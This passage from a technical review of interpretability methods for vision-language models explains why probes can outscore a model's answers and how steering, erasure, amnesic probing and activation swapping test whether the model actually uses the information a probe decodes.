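The effect could be large. If the filter removed 78% of the visual-attribute questions, as it did overall, the 32.0% of remaining questions that the 32B model got wrong would be about 7% of the pool. If the model answered all the discarded questions correctly, its accuracy on the full pool would be about 93%, about the same as the probe's on the filtered questions. The probe might also do better on the full pool, but it could beat the model by at most about 7 percentage points.

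A filter can even turn a model's bias into a cue for the opposite answer. Suppose the small model tended to answer "yes" on certain images and the filter kept only the cases where "no" was correct. A larger model with the same bias would wrongly answer "yes", while a probe could learn that the bias now predicts "no".

A researcher could isolate the effect by measuring the gap on the unfiltered pool or by filtering with an unrelated model. The best probe also beat the answers of Gemma 3 and LLaVA-NeXT, so similarity between models in the same family probably doesn't explain the whole gap, although questions that one VLM gets wrong are often hard for others.

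### The answer format

A model can have the right answer and still be marked wrong because of how it has to express that answer. In Kawasaki and colleagues' test, the model had to convert "yes" into 1 and "no" into 0. In open-ended classification, a model that answers "dog" when the label is "beagle" is marked wrong, even though it wasn't asked for the breed.

Comparing the model's scores for the allowed answers, instead of searching its generated text, and repeating the test with several formats can help show whether the answer format caused the error. Zhang and colleagues did both with LLaVA-1.5-7B. Different wordings changed ImageNet accuracy by no more than about 3 points. Computing the probability of every class name and choosing the highest raised accuracy from 22.8% to 35.3%. On a collection of car models, accuracy was 0.0% with open answers and up to 26.7% with the same kind of scoring,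 so the zero reflected the format much more than the model's ability to tell cars apart.

Fu and colleagues tried a more flexible correction, placing up to ten trainable vectors before the prompt and optimising them for each task. These vectors can clarify the instruction in ways that no wording could. Accuracy improved a little, mostly from the first one to five vectors, but stayed well below that of the encoder readout. An unclear prompt therefore explains only a small part of the gap on those tasks.

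### A lean towards one answer

Finally, the model's scores may separate the two classes well but its threshold may be in the wrong place. Let s be the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". The model answers "yes" whenever s is above 0. Suppose s averages 3 for images where "yes" is right and 1 where "no" is right, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The model then answers correctly for 99.9% of the first group and 15.9% of the second, or 58% overall. Moving the threshold from 0 to 2 raises accuracy to 84% in both groups. A probe would learn this shift and score 26 points higher than the model, even though the model's own scores already contained the information.

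The researcher can choose the threshold on a few dozen validation images and recompute response accuracy on the test set. Reporting the AUROC of s and the accuracy for each class also helps. Kawasaki and colleagues measure the gap with plain accuracy, which cannot distinguish a misplaced threshold from missing information. If the training was long enough, their upper-layer result is some evidence against a simple bias toward one answer, since a threshold shift should be among the easiest things for the last layers to learn.

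With many classes, the equivalent correction subtracts the model's preference for each name in the absence of the image. Zhang and colleagues ranked the class names by

t · p(name | image, prompt) + (1 − t) · p(name | prompt)

With t above 1, a name scores lower if the model assigns it a high probability without the image. This raised ImageNet accuracy from 35.3% to 47.6%. Scoring the names and correcting for preferences together closed 24.8 points of the 54.1-point gap between the open answers and the last-token probe, leaving 29.3 points for other explanations, including the probe's labels.

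A model's bias toward an answer can also depend on the image, in which case no single threshold can correct it. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used pictures of familiar things altered so that the count of some feature was unusual, as with a five-legged dog. At every layer, MLP probes at the last prompt token estimated the probability of each count from 1 to 9. Qwen models sometimes gave the usual count instead of the true one. In 49.8% of these cases for the 3B model and 62.5% for the 7B model, a probe at some intermediate layer gave the true count a probability above 50% before the usual count took over in later layers. These figures include only layers where the probe was more than 90% accurate on held-out data, which limits the risk of counting lucky guesses.

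This is stronger evidence than an overall gap because it concerns individual wrong answers at the position where the model forms them. It also changes the explanation for the errors, since the true count seems to have been available at the last token and then overridden by a competing expectation. However, the probes were non-linear and had labels that the model lacked, so they may have computed the count themselves.

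## Testing whether the model uses what a probe finds

A property can be linearly decodable without deciding the model's answer, since a probe can be right when the model is wrong. Agreement between the probe and the model also proves little, because a dog probe and a VLM may both be right about every photograph while the model's answer depends on a different direction in the activation vector. To find out whether the model uses what the probe reads, a researcher has to change the hidden states and see whether the output changes.

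### Information the answer does not need

Much of the information a VLM encodes about an image is irrelevant to the question. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) gave computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple objects to Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-NeXT and Llama 3.2 Vision. They asked each model to say in one word whether an object, such as a blue cylinder, was in the image, and trained probes to recover other facts about the scene. The probes took as input the hidden states, the highest final logits, or the output of a method called the tuned lens.

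The tuned lens is a refinement of the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The logit lens applies the model's last steps to an earlier hidden state:

logit lens: U · norm(h(l))

tuned lens: U · norm(A(l) · h(l) + c(l))

where U is the unembedding matrix. The logit lens gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. Early layers may hold information along directions that the unembedding does not read, so the tuned lens first applies a matrix A(l) and a constant vector c(l), trained separately for each layer to match the model's final prediction. Fedzechkina and colleagues used it to get a score for "yes" and for "no" at every layer.

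The table shows probe accuracy for Qwen3-VL. "Target" is the object in the question, and "background" means all the others.

| Property | Best hidden state | "Yes" and "no" at every layer (tuned lens) | Top 2 final logits | Top 30–40 final logits | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target colour | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| Target material | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Background colour | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
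| Background material | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The hidden states contain much information that hardly affects the choice between "yes" and "no". But Fedzechkina and colleagues overstate how much when they write that hidden states predict all background attributes with near-ceiling accuracy. Accuracy is 0.58 for background material and does not exceed 0.83 for any background attribute in any of the three models. The probes were also three-layer neural networks, so these results do not show that the properties are linearly decodable.

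Some of the information about the target comes from the question. Every question names the target's shape, so the perfect score for shape (1.00 in all three models) doesn't require the image. Many questions also name the colour. When Fedzechkina and colleagues separated mentioned from unmentioned attributes, probes on the final logits still predicted the unmentioned ones above chance, though less accurately.

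To answer whether there is a blue cylinder, the model has to compare the colour in the question with the colours in the picture, so the 0.16 doesn't show that it doesn't use colour. The probes for target attributes used only questions whose right answer was "yes", and that answer is the same whether the cylinder is blue or red. The model can therefore use a property fully and leave almost no trace of it in the answer's scores. Decoding from the output or from the hidden states cannot settle what the model used.

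### Steering along the probe's direction

Steering adds a chosen direction to the hidden state and lets the run continue:

h′ = h + α · s

where s is a vector of length 1 and α sets the size of the push. If a push towards "dog" makes the model report a dog, and the opposite push makes it stop, the later layers respond to that direction.

Pushing an activation too far reveals little about the model's normal behaviour. Suppose photographs with dogs average 6 along s and those without average 2. With α = 4, a typical photograph without a dog moves to the dog average, but with α = 40 it moves to 42, far outside the range of real photographs. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which steers models from one language to another, therefore measures pushes in units of the average gap between the two groups. It also repeats each push with the same length in random directions. If random pushes change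 the answer as often, the original push is only disrupting the model's processing.

Damaging a model's activations can look like successful steering, especially on yes/no questions. When Fedzechkina and colleagues added noise to pictures that contained the object, all three VLMs switched from "yes" to "no", and under strong noise their accuracy fell towards 0% rather than the chance level of 50%. An intervention that only garbles the activations might have the same effect, so a researcher who steers only from "dog" to "no dog" could mistake damage for control over the concept. In *FLIP*, Juanico and Atienza likewise warn that a change in behaviour may reflect better use of the image, unstable output or degradation. They varied the strength of an intervention on the final normalised state and found that detection and counting improved only within a limited range. Weaker interventions had no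 effect, and stronger ones did harm. As a check, they also tested a left/right task on which they expected not to see this pattern, and it did not appear.

A null result is hard to interpret too. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), researchers steered a text model at layer 20 by adding a vector 40% as long as the hidden state, in the direction that most raised a probe's score for a different answer. This changed none of 400 answers, even at the position just before the answer, where they had expected it to work. At other positions it changed the next word in 20 of 400 cases, so the code was running. They concluded that the test had failed, not that the model ignored the information. The probe may have missed part of what the model uses, or the steering may have moved the hidden state outside its usual range.

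A probe's weights can also be a poor direction for pushing activations. In the earlier example with two coordinates, the class means differ by 1 in both, but the second coordinate is ten times noisier, so the best probe weights the first 100 times as heavily. Pushing along those weights barely moves the second coordinate, whereas a real change from one class to the other moves both equally. If the model uses the second coordinate to detect the property, the push has almost no effect, even though the model uses the property. Pushing along the difference between the class means avoids this problem.

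*Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) takes the difference between an object's vectors in two runs on the same image. The prompts come before the image and differ only in which object they refer to, so the subtraction removes the object's appearance and leaves the effect of being referred to.

A test of whether the model uses a direction found by a probe must measure the model's output. *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology* (2026) steers the image tokens of 15 objects in Qwen2.5-VL-7B along a probe's direction for horizontal position, and measures how far the probe's estimate moves. The paper calls this its strongest evidence that the model uses the direction. But the researchers chose the direction because the probe responds to it, so a change in the probe's estimate doesn't show whether the model's answers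 change.

### Erasing the direction

Erasure tests whether the model needs the information. The researcher removes the part of the hidden state that lies along the probe's weights w:

h′ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) · w

Setting the activations' component along the probe's direction to zero gives every image the same probe score. If the model's answers get worse, and removing a random direction does less harm, the model probably relied on something in the erased direction. *Steering the Language Axis* refines this test by setting the component to its average instead of zero. If all images lie between 40 and 44 along the direction, setting them to 0 is itself a large change, while setting them to 42 is not.

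A single projection often leaves some of the information behind. If two coordinates both encode the dog, a probe may rely on only the first, and erasing that one leaves the second. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a probe, erased its directions, trained another on what remained, and continued until no linear probe beat guessing the most common label by more than one percentage point. They applied this to the last layer of BERT, whose vectors have 768 numbers, and measured how well BERT still predicted words. Before erasure, BERT was right 94% of the time.

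| Erased property | Probe accuracy before erasure | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
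| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes detected the start of a phrase in BERT's activations with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common label, yet erasing this information did not hurt BERT's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not predict how much erasing a property would hurt performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, so their null result applies only to processing after the erasure.

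The row for grammatical relations shows a problem with repeated erasure. Removing 738 of 768 directions leaves little information of any kind, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the experiments and found that random removal did more damage than targeted removal in two of them. They then tried mean projection, which removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's average and the average of all the others. Erasing grammatical relations this way took 41 directions instead of 779. Word accuracy fell to 79%, compared with 94% after random removal and 9% after repeated erasure. Grammatical relations still mattered, but most of the original damage came from the erasure method. LEACE, which provably removes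 all linear information about a property, gave similar results.

Erasure can also remove features that merely accompany the property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this can happen even when the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Their proof concerns probes that maximise the margin, the distance from the dividing line to the nearest examples. Here is a small case, in which the first number encodes the dog and the second encodes grass:

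| Photograph | Before erasure | After erasing the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Dog on a road | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
| Empty road | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Empty lawn | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |

The first number alone separates the photographs with dogs from those without, with a margin of 1. A probe that weights both numbers equally has a margin of 1.41, so training produces that probe instead. Now suppose the model answers "Is there grass?" from the second number alone. Before erasure, it is right about all four photographs. After erasure, the dog on grass and the empty road have the same two numbers, so the model must get one of them wrong. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the model used the presence of a dog to answer the question about grass.

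The data in this example are balanced, with half the dogs on grass, but that did not prevent the error. Grass misled the probe because it matched the dog label in the photographs closest to the dividing line. Mean projection would do better here. The dogs average (2, 0) and the others (−2, 0), so it would erase only the first number. It has no such advantage when dogs are on grass more often. Kumar and colleagues include amnesic probing among the methods at risk.

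If erasing information from a VLM's last token doesn't change the output, the reason may only be that the model has other copies of that information. For example, if a researcher erases information about a dog from the last token after layer 15, the image tokens still contain it, and attention in layer 16 can copy it back. To rule this out, the researcher has to repeat the erasure at every later layer.

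### Swapping activations between two inputs

Instead of constructing a push, the researcher can copy a value from a run on image B into a run on image A with the same question, as Salazar and colleagues did in their patching experiments. To test a probe, the swap should include only its direction, written here as d with length 1:

h′(A) = h(A) + (d · h(B) − d · h(A)) · d

If A shows a dog and B does not, and the answer switches to "no" after the swap, the swapped component was sufficient to change the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also distinguishes swapping, which tests sufficiency, from removal, which tests whether losing the information has an effect. Another advantage of swapping is that the model actually produced the value used along d.

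Swapping whole vectors is a weaker test of a probe because it transfers everything in the vector, not only what the probe found. After the final layer, swapping the last token's whole vector always transfers the first word of the answer, regardless of what any probe has found.

Dai, Wang and Xie (2026), in *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, swapped whole vectors in a task where VLMs chose items from a grid of cards under several constraints, such as a budget. Linear probes at the last prompt token could partly predict which items belonged to the right solution, with an AUROC of 0.69–0.73 for grids of eight cards, but the models rarely gave a valid answer. To test whether changing the states could help, they made one wrong card look more attractive, kept the cases where this made the model fail, and copied in states from the run with the original card. As a control, they copied states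 from an unrelated grid that the model had solved.

With four cards, copying every prompt position after the first layer of Qwen2.5-VL-3B repaired 96% of the failures, against 0% for the control. This early success mostly confirms that the method works, since it amounts to giving the model the original picture. Three later results are more informative:

- After layer 25 of 36, copying all positions still repaired 88%.
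- At the same layer, the advantage over the control was 37 percentage points for the image tokens alone, 36 for the text tokens alone and 88 for both together. Either group left in place could evidently keep the wrong choice alive.
- After layer 28, copying all positions repaired only 3%.

The prompt could still have mattered in the last result. A complete swap fixes the first token of the answer, but the answer names several items. The model computes each later token at a new position, where 28 layers of attention collect information from the unrepaired prompt. Dai and colleagues therefore treat the range of successful layers as a property of the intervention and do not claim that the error arises there. Swaps for the last prompt token are easiest to interpret when the answer is a single word.

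Swapping activations along one direction can also produce a false positive, as Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described in 2024. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for dogs and −1 otherwise, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, but changing it would affect a later layer. A direction that combines both equally separates the dogs perfectly. Replacing a non-dog photograph's value along this direction with a dog photograph's turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1), and the output changes because of the second number, which never varies in normal use. Repeating the swap with each part of the direction separately can reveal this problem.

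### Driving scenes that differ in one thing

These tests all depend on a direction that captures the concept and little else. Theodoridis and colleagues tried to find such directions using counterfactual images. In a driving simulator, they rendered the same street with and without a pedestrian, or with the same truck signalling left or right. They did this for eight contrasts, at distances from 5 to 50 metres, with 500 images per class at each distance. Background, weather and lighting match across the classes, so a probe cannot use them to tell the classes apart.

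They tested Ovis2.5-2B, InternVL3.5-2B, Qwen3-VL-2B, two training versions of VST-3B, and DriveFusionQA, which its developers had tuned for driving. Each probe on the language model took as input the average of the image tokens, concatenated with the last token. The table summarises the results for all six models, but its steering column, which the next paragraphs explain, excludes DriveFusionQA.

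| Difference between the images | Probe accuracy | Positions steered | Steering success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present or absent | Almost perfect at 5–20 m, lower at 30–50 m | Image tokens | 94–100% |
| Traffic barrel present or absent | The same, with a larger drop at long range | Image tokens | 100% |
| 0 to 4 pedestrians | Good at short range, then declining | Image tokens | 74–98% |
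| 0 to 4 barrels | Slightly better than for pedestrians | Image tokens | 43–71% |
| Truck's left or right blinker | High at 5–10 m, poor from 20 m | Image tokens and last token | 77–100% |
| Pedestrian on the left or right of the road | High, even at longer range | Image tokens and last token | 88–100% |
| Pedestrian walking left or right | Low at every distance | | No clear effect |
| Bicycle moving left or right | Moderate at short range, near chance from 20 m | | No clear effect |

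Greater distance reduced accuracy mostly in the vision encoder, although the language model recovered some of the loss. In Ovis2.5, chance-corrected accuracy for a pedestrian at 50 metres rose by 32% between the first and last language-model layers. For the orientation of nearby bicycles, the problem was in the language model. Probes that kept the left and right halves of the picture separate did well in the encoders of Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL, but the language model never turned that arrangement into a clear direction.

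Theodoridis and colleagues used two checks to test whether the probes had learned concepts. First, they compared the directions defined by different probes' last-token weights. The direction for "pedestrian present" was more similar to the one for "barrel present" than to those for other concepts. The two count directions were paired in the same way, as were the two left/right position directions. The pairing was less clear in InternVL3.5, and the orientation directions had a cosine similarity of at most 0.20. The pairing is reassuring, but it could also arise if the probes detected any obstacle in the road, because the simulated streets never contrast a pedestrian with a barrel.

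Second, they applied the probes unchanged to real photographs with pedestrians about 5 metres away. The probes correctly identified whether pedestrians were present in 82–98% of 168 photographs, and how many there were in 62–90% of 52. These results rule out reliance on the simulator's graphics. However, the counting test is small, so Qwen3-VL's 32 correct out of 52 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 48% to 74%.

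### What the steering showed

For steering, the researchers asked each model to describe an image and added the probe's direction to its activations. In one image, adding the "no person" direction made Ovis2.5 stop mentioning a person crossing the road, but it still described the red barn and the cornfields. The researchers tested 50 images per contrast and tried five strengths on each. They counted a case as a success if at least one strength changed the description to the target state and left the rest accurate. They excluded images whose original description did not mention the concept.

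The presence and count experiments changed only the image tokens, at the first layer. The experiments on the blinker and the side of the road changed the image tokens and the last token together, at later layers. No experiment changed the last token alone, so none shows that the model uses the direction a last-token probe finds. The presence results concern what the image tokens supply to the rest of the network.

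Theodoridis and colleagues report no comparison with random directions, which matters most for contrasts with two outcomes. If a strong push only confused the model, so that it named the left or right blinker at random, it would still name the target side at least once in five independent tries 97% of the time. Pure confusion is less likely because the rest of the description had to stay accurate, but that requirement doesn't rule it out. Changing one pedestrian into two is harder to do by accident, so the counting results may be better evidence despite their lower success rates.

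The direction the researchers added also has a problem. The probes read standardised vectors, and the researchers divided each probe weight by its coordinate's standard deviation before adding the result to the raw activations. Dividing gives the correct weights for reading a raw vector, but moving a raw vector by the same step as in the standardised space requires multiplying. If two coordinates have equal probe weights and standard deviations of 0.1 and 10, division makes the push on the first 10,000 times as large as the push on the second, measured in standard deviations. Most of the push therefore goes to coordinates that hardly vary, and it soon moves them outside their usual range. The method still worked, but this problem would have made a random-direction control even more useful.

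DriveFusionQA is the exception. Probes predicted the number of pedestrians well from its activations, but steering changed only 3 of 38 descriptions. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may have weakened the count's influence on the output. They add that the model often gave a stock reply, such as that the car was driving slowly, and that they had not searched extensively for the best layer or component to steer.

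### Perceptual and cognitive failure

Theodoridis and colleagues use probes to sort a VLM's mistakes into two types. A mistake is a perceptual failure if the information is not linearly decodable at the end of the network, and a cognitive failure if it is. For this comparison they trained new probes on the last token alone, after the final normalisation. The table shows the model's accuracy followed by the probe's, in per cent, at 5 metres, where guessing gives 50.

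| Model | Which blinker is on | Which way the pedestrian walks | Which way the bicycle moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 | 100 / 100 | 50 / 65 | 49 / 84 |
| InternVL3.5 | 50 / 100 | 53 / 63 | 50 / 79 |
| Qwen3-VL | 100 / 100 | 45 / 61 | 40 / 75 |
| VST, supervised training | 58 / 98 | 50 / 63 | 49 / 86 |
| VST, with reinforcement learning | 81 / 100 | 50 / 67 | 38 / 87 |
| DriveFusionQA | 50 / 89 | 50 / 67 | 50 / 79 |

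The failure to identify the pedestrian's direction is mainly perceptual, while InternVL3.5's failure on the blinker is clearly cognitive. A better vision encoder might therefore help with the pedestrian but is unlikely to help with the blinker.

The term "cognitive failure" describes a gap between two accuracies without identifying its cause. A model that always names the same side would score exactly 50% on a balanced test, so some of the failures with that score may come from a misplaced threshold. Whether a model shows a cognitive failure can also depend on the prompt. When the researchers left out the list of possible answers and compared the probabilities of "left" and "right", Ovis2.5's accuracy on the blinker fell from 100% to 50%.

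Some of the gap may arise because several tokens with similar meanings share the probability that would otherwise go to the expected answer. Theodoridis and colleagues trained a classifier on the final logits and restricted it to a few of the roughly 150,000 entries. In many cases it nearly matched the probe by relying on words close in meaning to the answers, such as variants of "none" or the Chinese for "right side". In other cases it found nothing useful, or used unrelated tokens that probably reflected quirks of the training set, which had only 24 images per class.

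InternVL3.5 answered the blinker question at chance, so the natural difference between the left and right images did not change its answer. Yet steering along the blinker direction changed the side it described in 26 of 31 cases. The prompts differed, and confusion may account for part of the success. But strong steering along a direction can also change a model's output even when the normal variation along that direction does not. Successful steering therefore shows that the model can respond to a direction, but not that it does so in ordinary use.

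### Decodable after it has stopped mattering

Information can also stay decodable at positions that later layers no longer use. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* tested this in Qwen3-VL-8B on diagrams of labelled shapes joined by arrows. At several depths, the researchers took the image positions where a probe beat chance and replaced their activations with an average vector. They compared the resulting drop in accuracy with the drop from replacing the same number of random positions. On questions about a node's shape, replacing the probe-selected positions lowered accuracy by 52 points more than replacing random ones at the language model's input, 10 points more halfway through the layers, and no more just before the last layer. Probe accuracy at the image positions hardly changed over the same range.

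The experiment replaced whole vectors, so it shows where the model gets its information but not which direction within those vectors it uses. It also can't test tasks the model already fails. When asked which way an arrow pointed, the model was right only 54% of the time before the replacement, so its accuracy could barely fall.

Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, found a similar decline in LLaVA-NeXT 7B. Linear probes on the average image token could identify the ImageNet class throughout the language model. To test whether the model used this information, the researchers added the difference between the average vectors of two randomly chosen classes at every image token. GPT-4o mini rated how far the resulting description had moved towards the target class and how coherent it was, and human raters largely agreed with its scores.

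Steering worked best in the early layers and weakened with depth. It seldom simply replaced the original content with the target. Steering a photograph of hay bales towards "pizza" produced an outdoor picnic, and moderate steering turned two lions into two people in lion costumes.

Rajaram and colleagues suspected that later layers no longer use the image tokens, so they tested the effect of setting all of these tokens to zero at a given layer. After layer 12, this had almost no effect on the descriptions' coherence. They infer that the image information has moved to the text tokens by then. However, a coherent description can still get the picture wrong, so this result alone does not show that the text tokens held all the details. The weak effect of late steering is better evidence for the inference because it concerns the description's content.

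Directions taken from text steered the model no better than random vectors when applied to image tokens. This was true of both the difference between two class names' unembedding vectors and the difference between the model's hidden states for those names. The logit lens can find an object's name at an image token, but this does not mean that the model uses the direction of that name to identify the object there.

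*Line of Sight* also looks for directions without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions:

h ≈ b + a₁ · v₁ + a₂ · v₂ + …

where b is a constant vector, the v's are the dictionary, and nearly all the a's are zero for any one input. Rajaram and colleagues trained one at each of five layers on images with captions. Each had about 32,000 directions, of which about five were active at a time. A combination of only 20 of these directions steered about as well as the original difference between two classes, and the chosen directions responded to pictures of the classes concerned. Adding a single direction related to water at all image tokens put a moat into the description of a cannon on dry land.

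The dictionary gives some independent support to the class directions, since it was learned without class labels and still contains their components. Replacing the image tokens with the dictionary's reconstructions lowered benchmark accuracy only slightly, but replacing all tokens lowered it nearly to chance. A dictionary of this kind would therefore be risky to use at the last token, where accuracy lost through reconstruction could be mistaken for an effect of the concept.

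### A test for the last token

A direct test of a last-token probe could combine these methods. The researcher asks the same yes/no question about both images in a counterfactual pair, such as the same street with and without a pedestrian, and keeps the pairs for which the model answers correctly both times. They train a probe on other streets to find a direction in the last-token activations. They then swap only the component along that direction between the two images in each pair, at one layer and all later ones, and record the score for "yes" minus the score for "no".

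Suppose the two images' scores differ by 6 points, and swapping the whole vector moves the score by 6. If swapping only the probe's direction moves the score by 4, and swapping random directions moves it by 0.1 on average, the probe's direction accounts for about two thirds of the effect. If swapping the probe's direction moves the score by only 0.2, the answer probably depends on other directions in the vector, even if the probe classifies every image correctly. The researcher should also swap a direction that encodes something unrelated to the question, such as the weather. That direction may be just as easy to decode, but swapping it should not change the answer.
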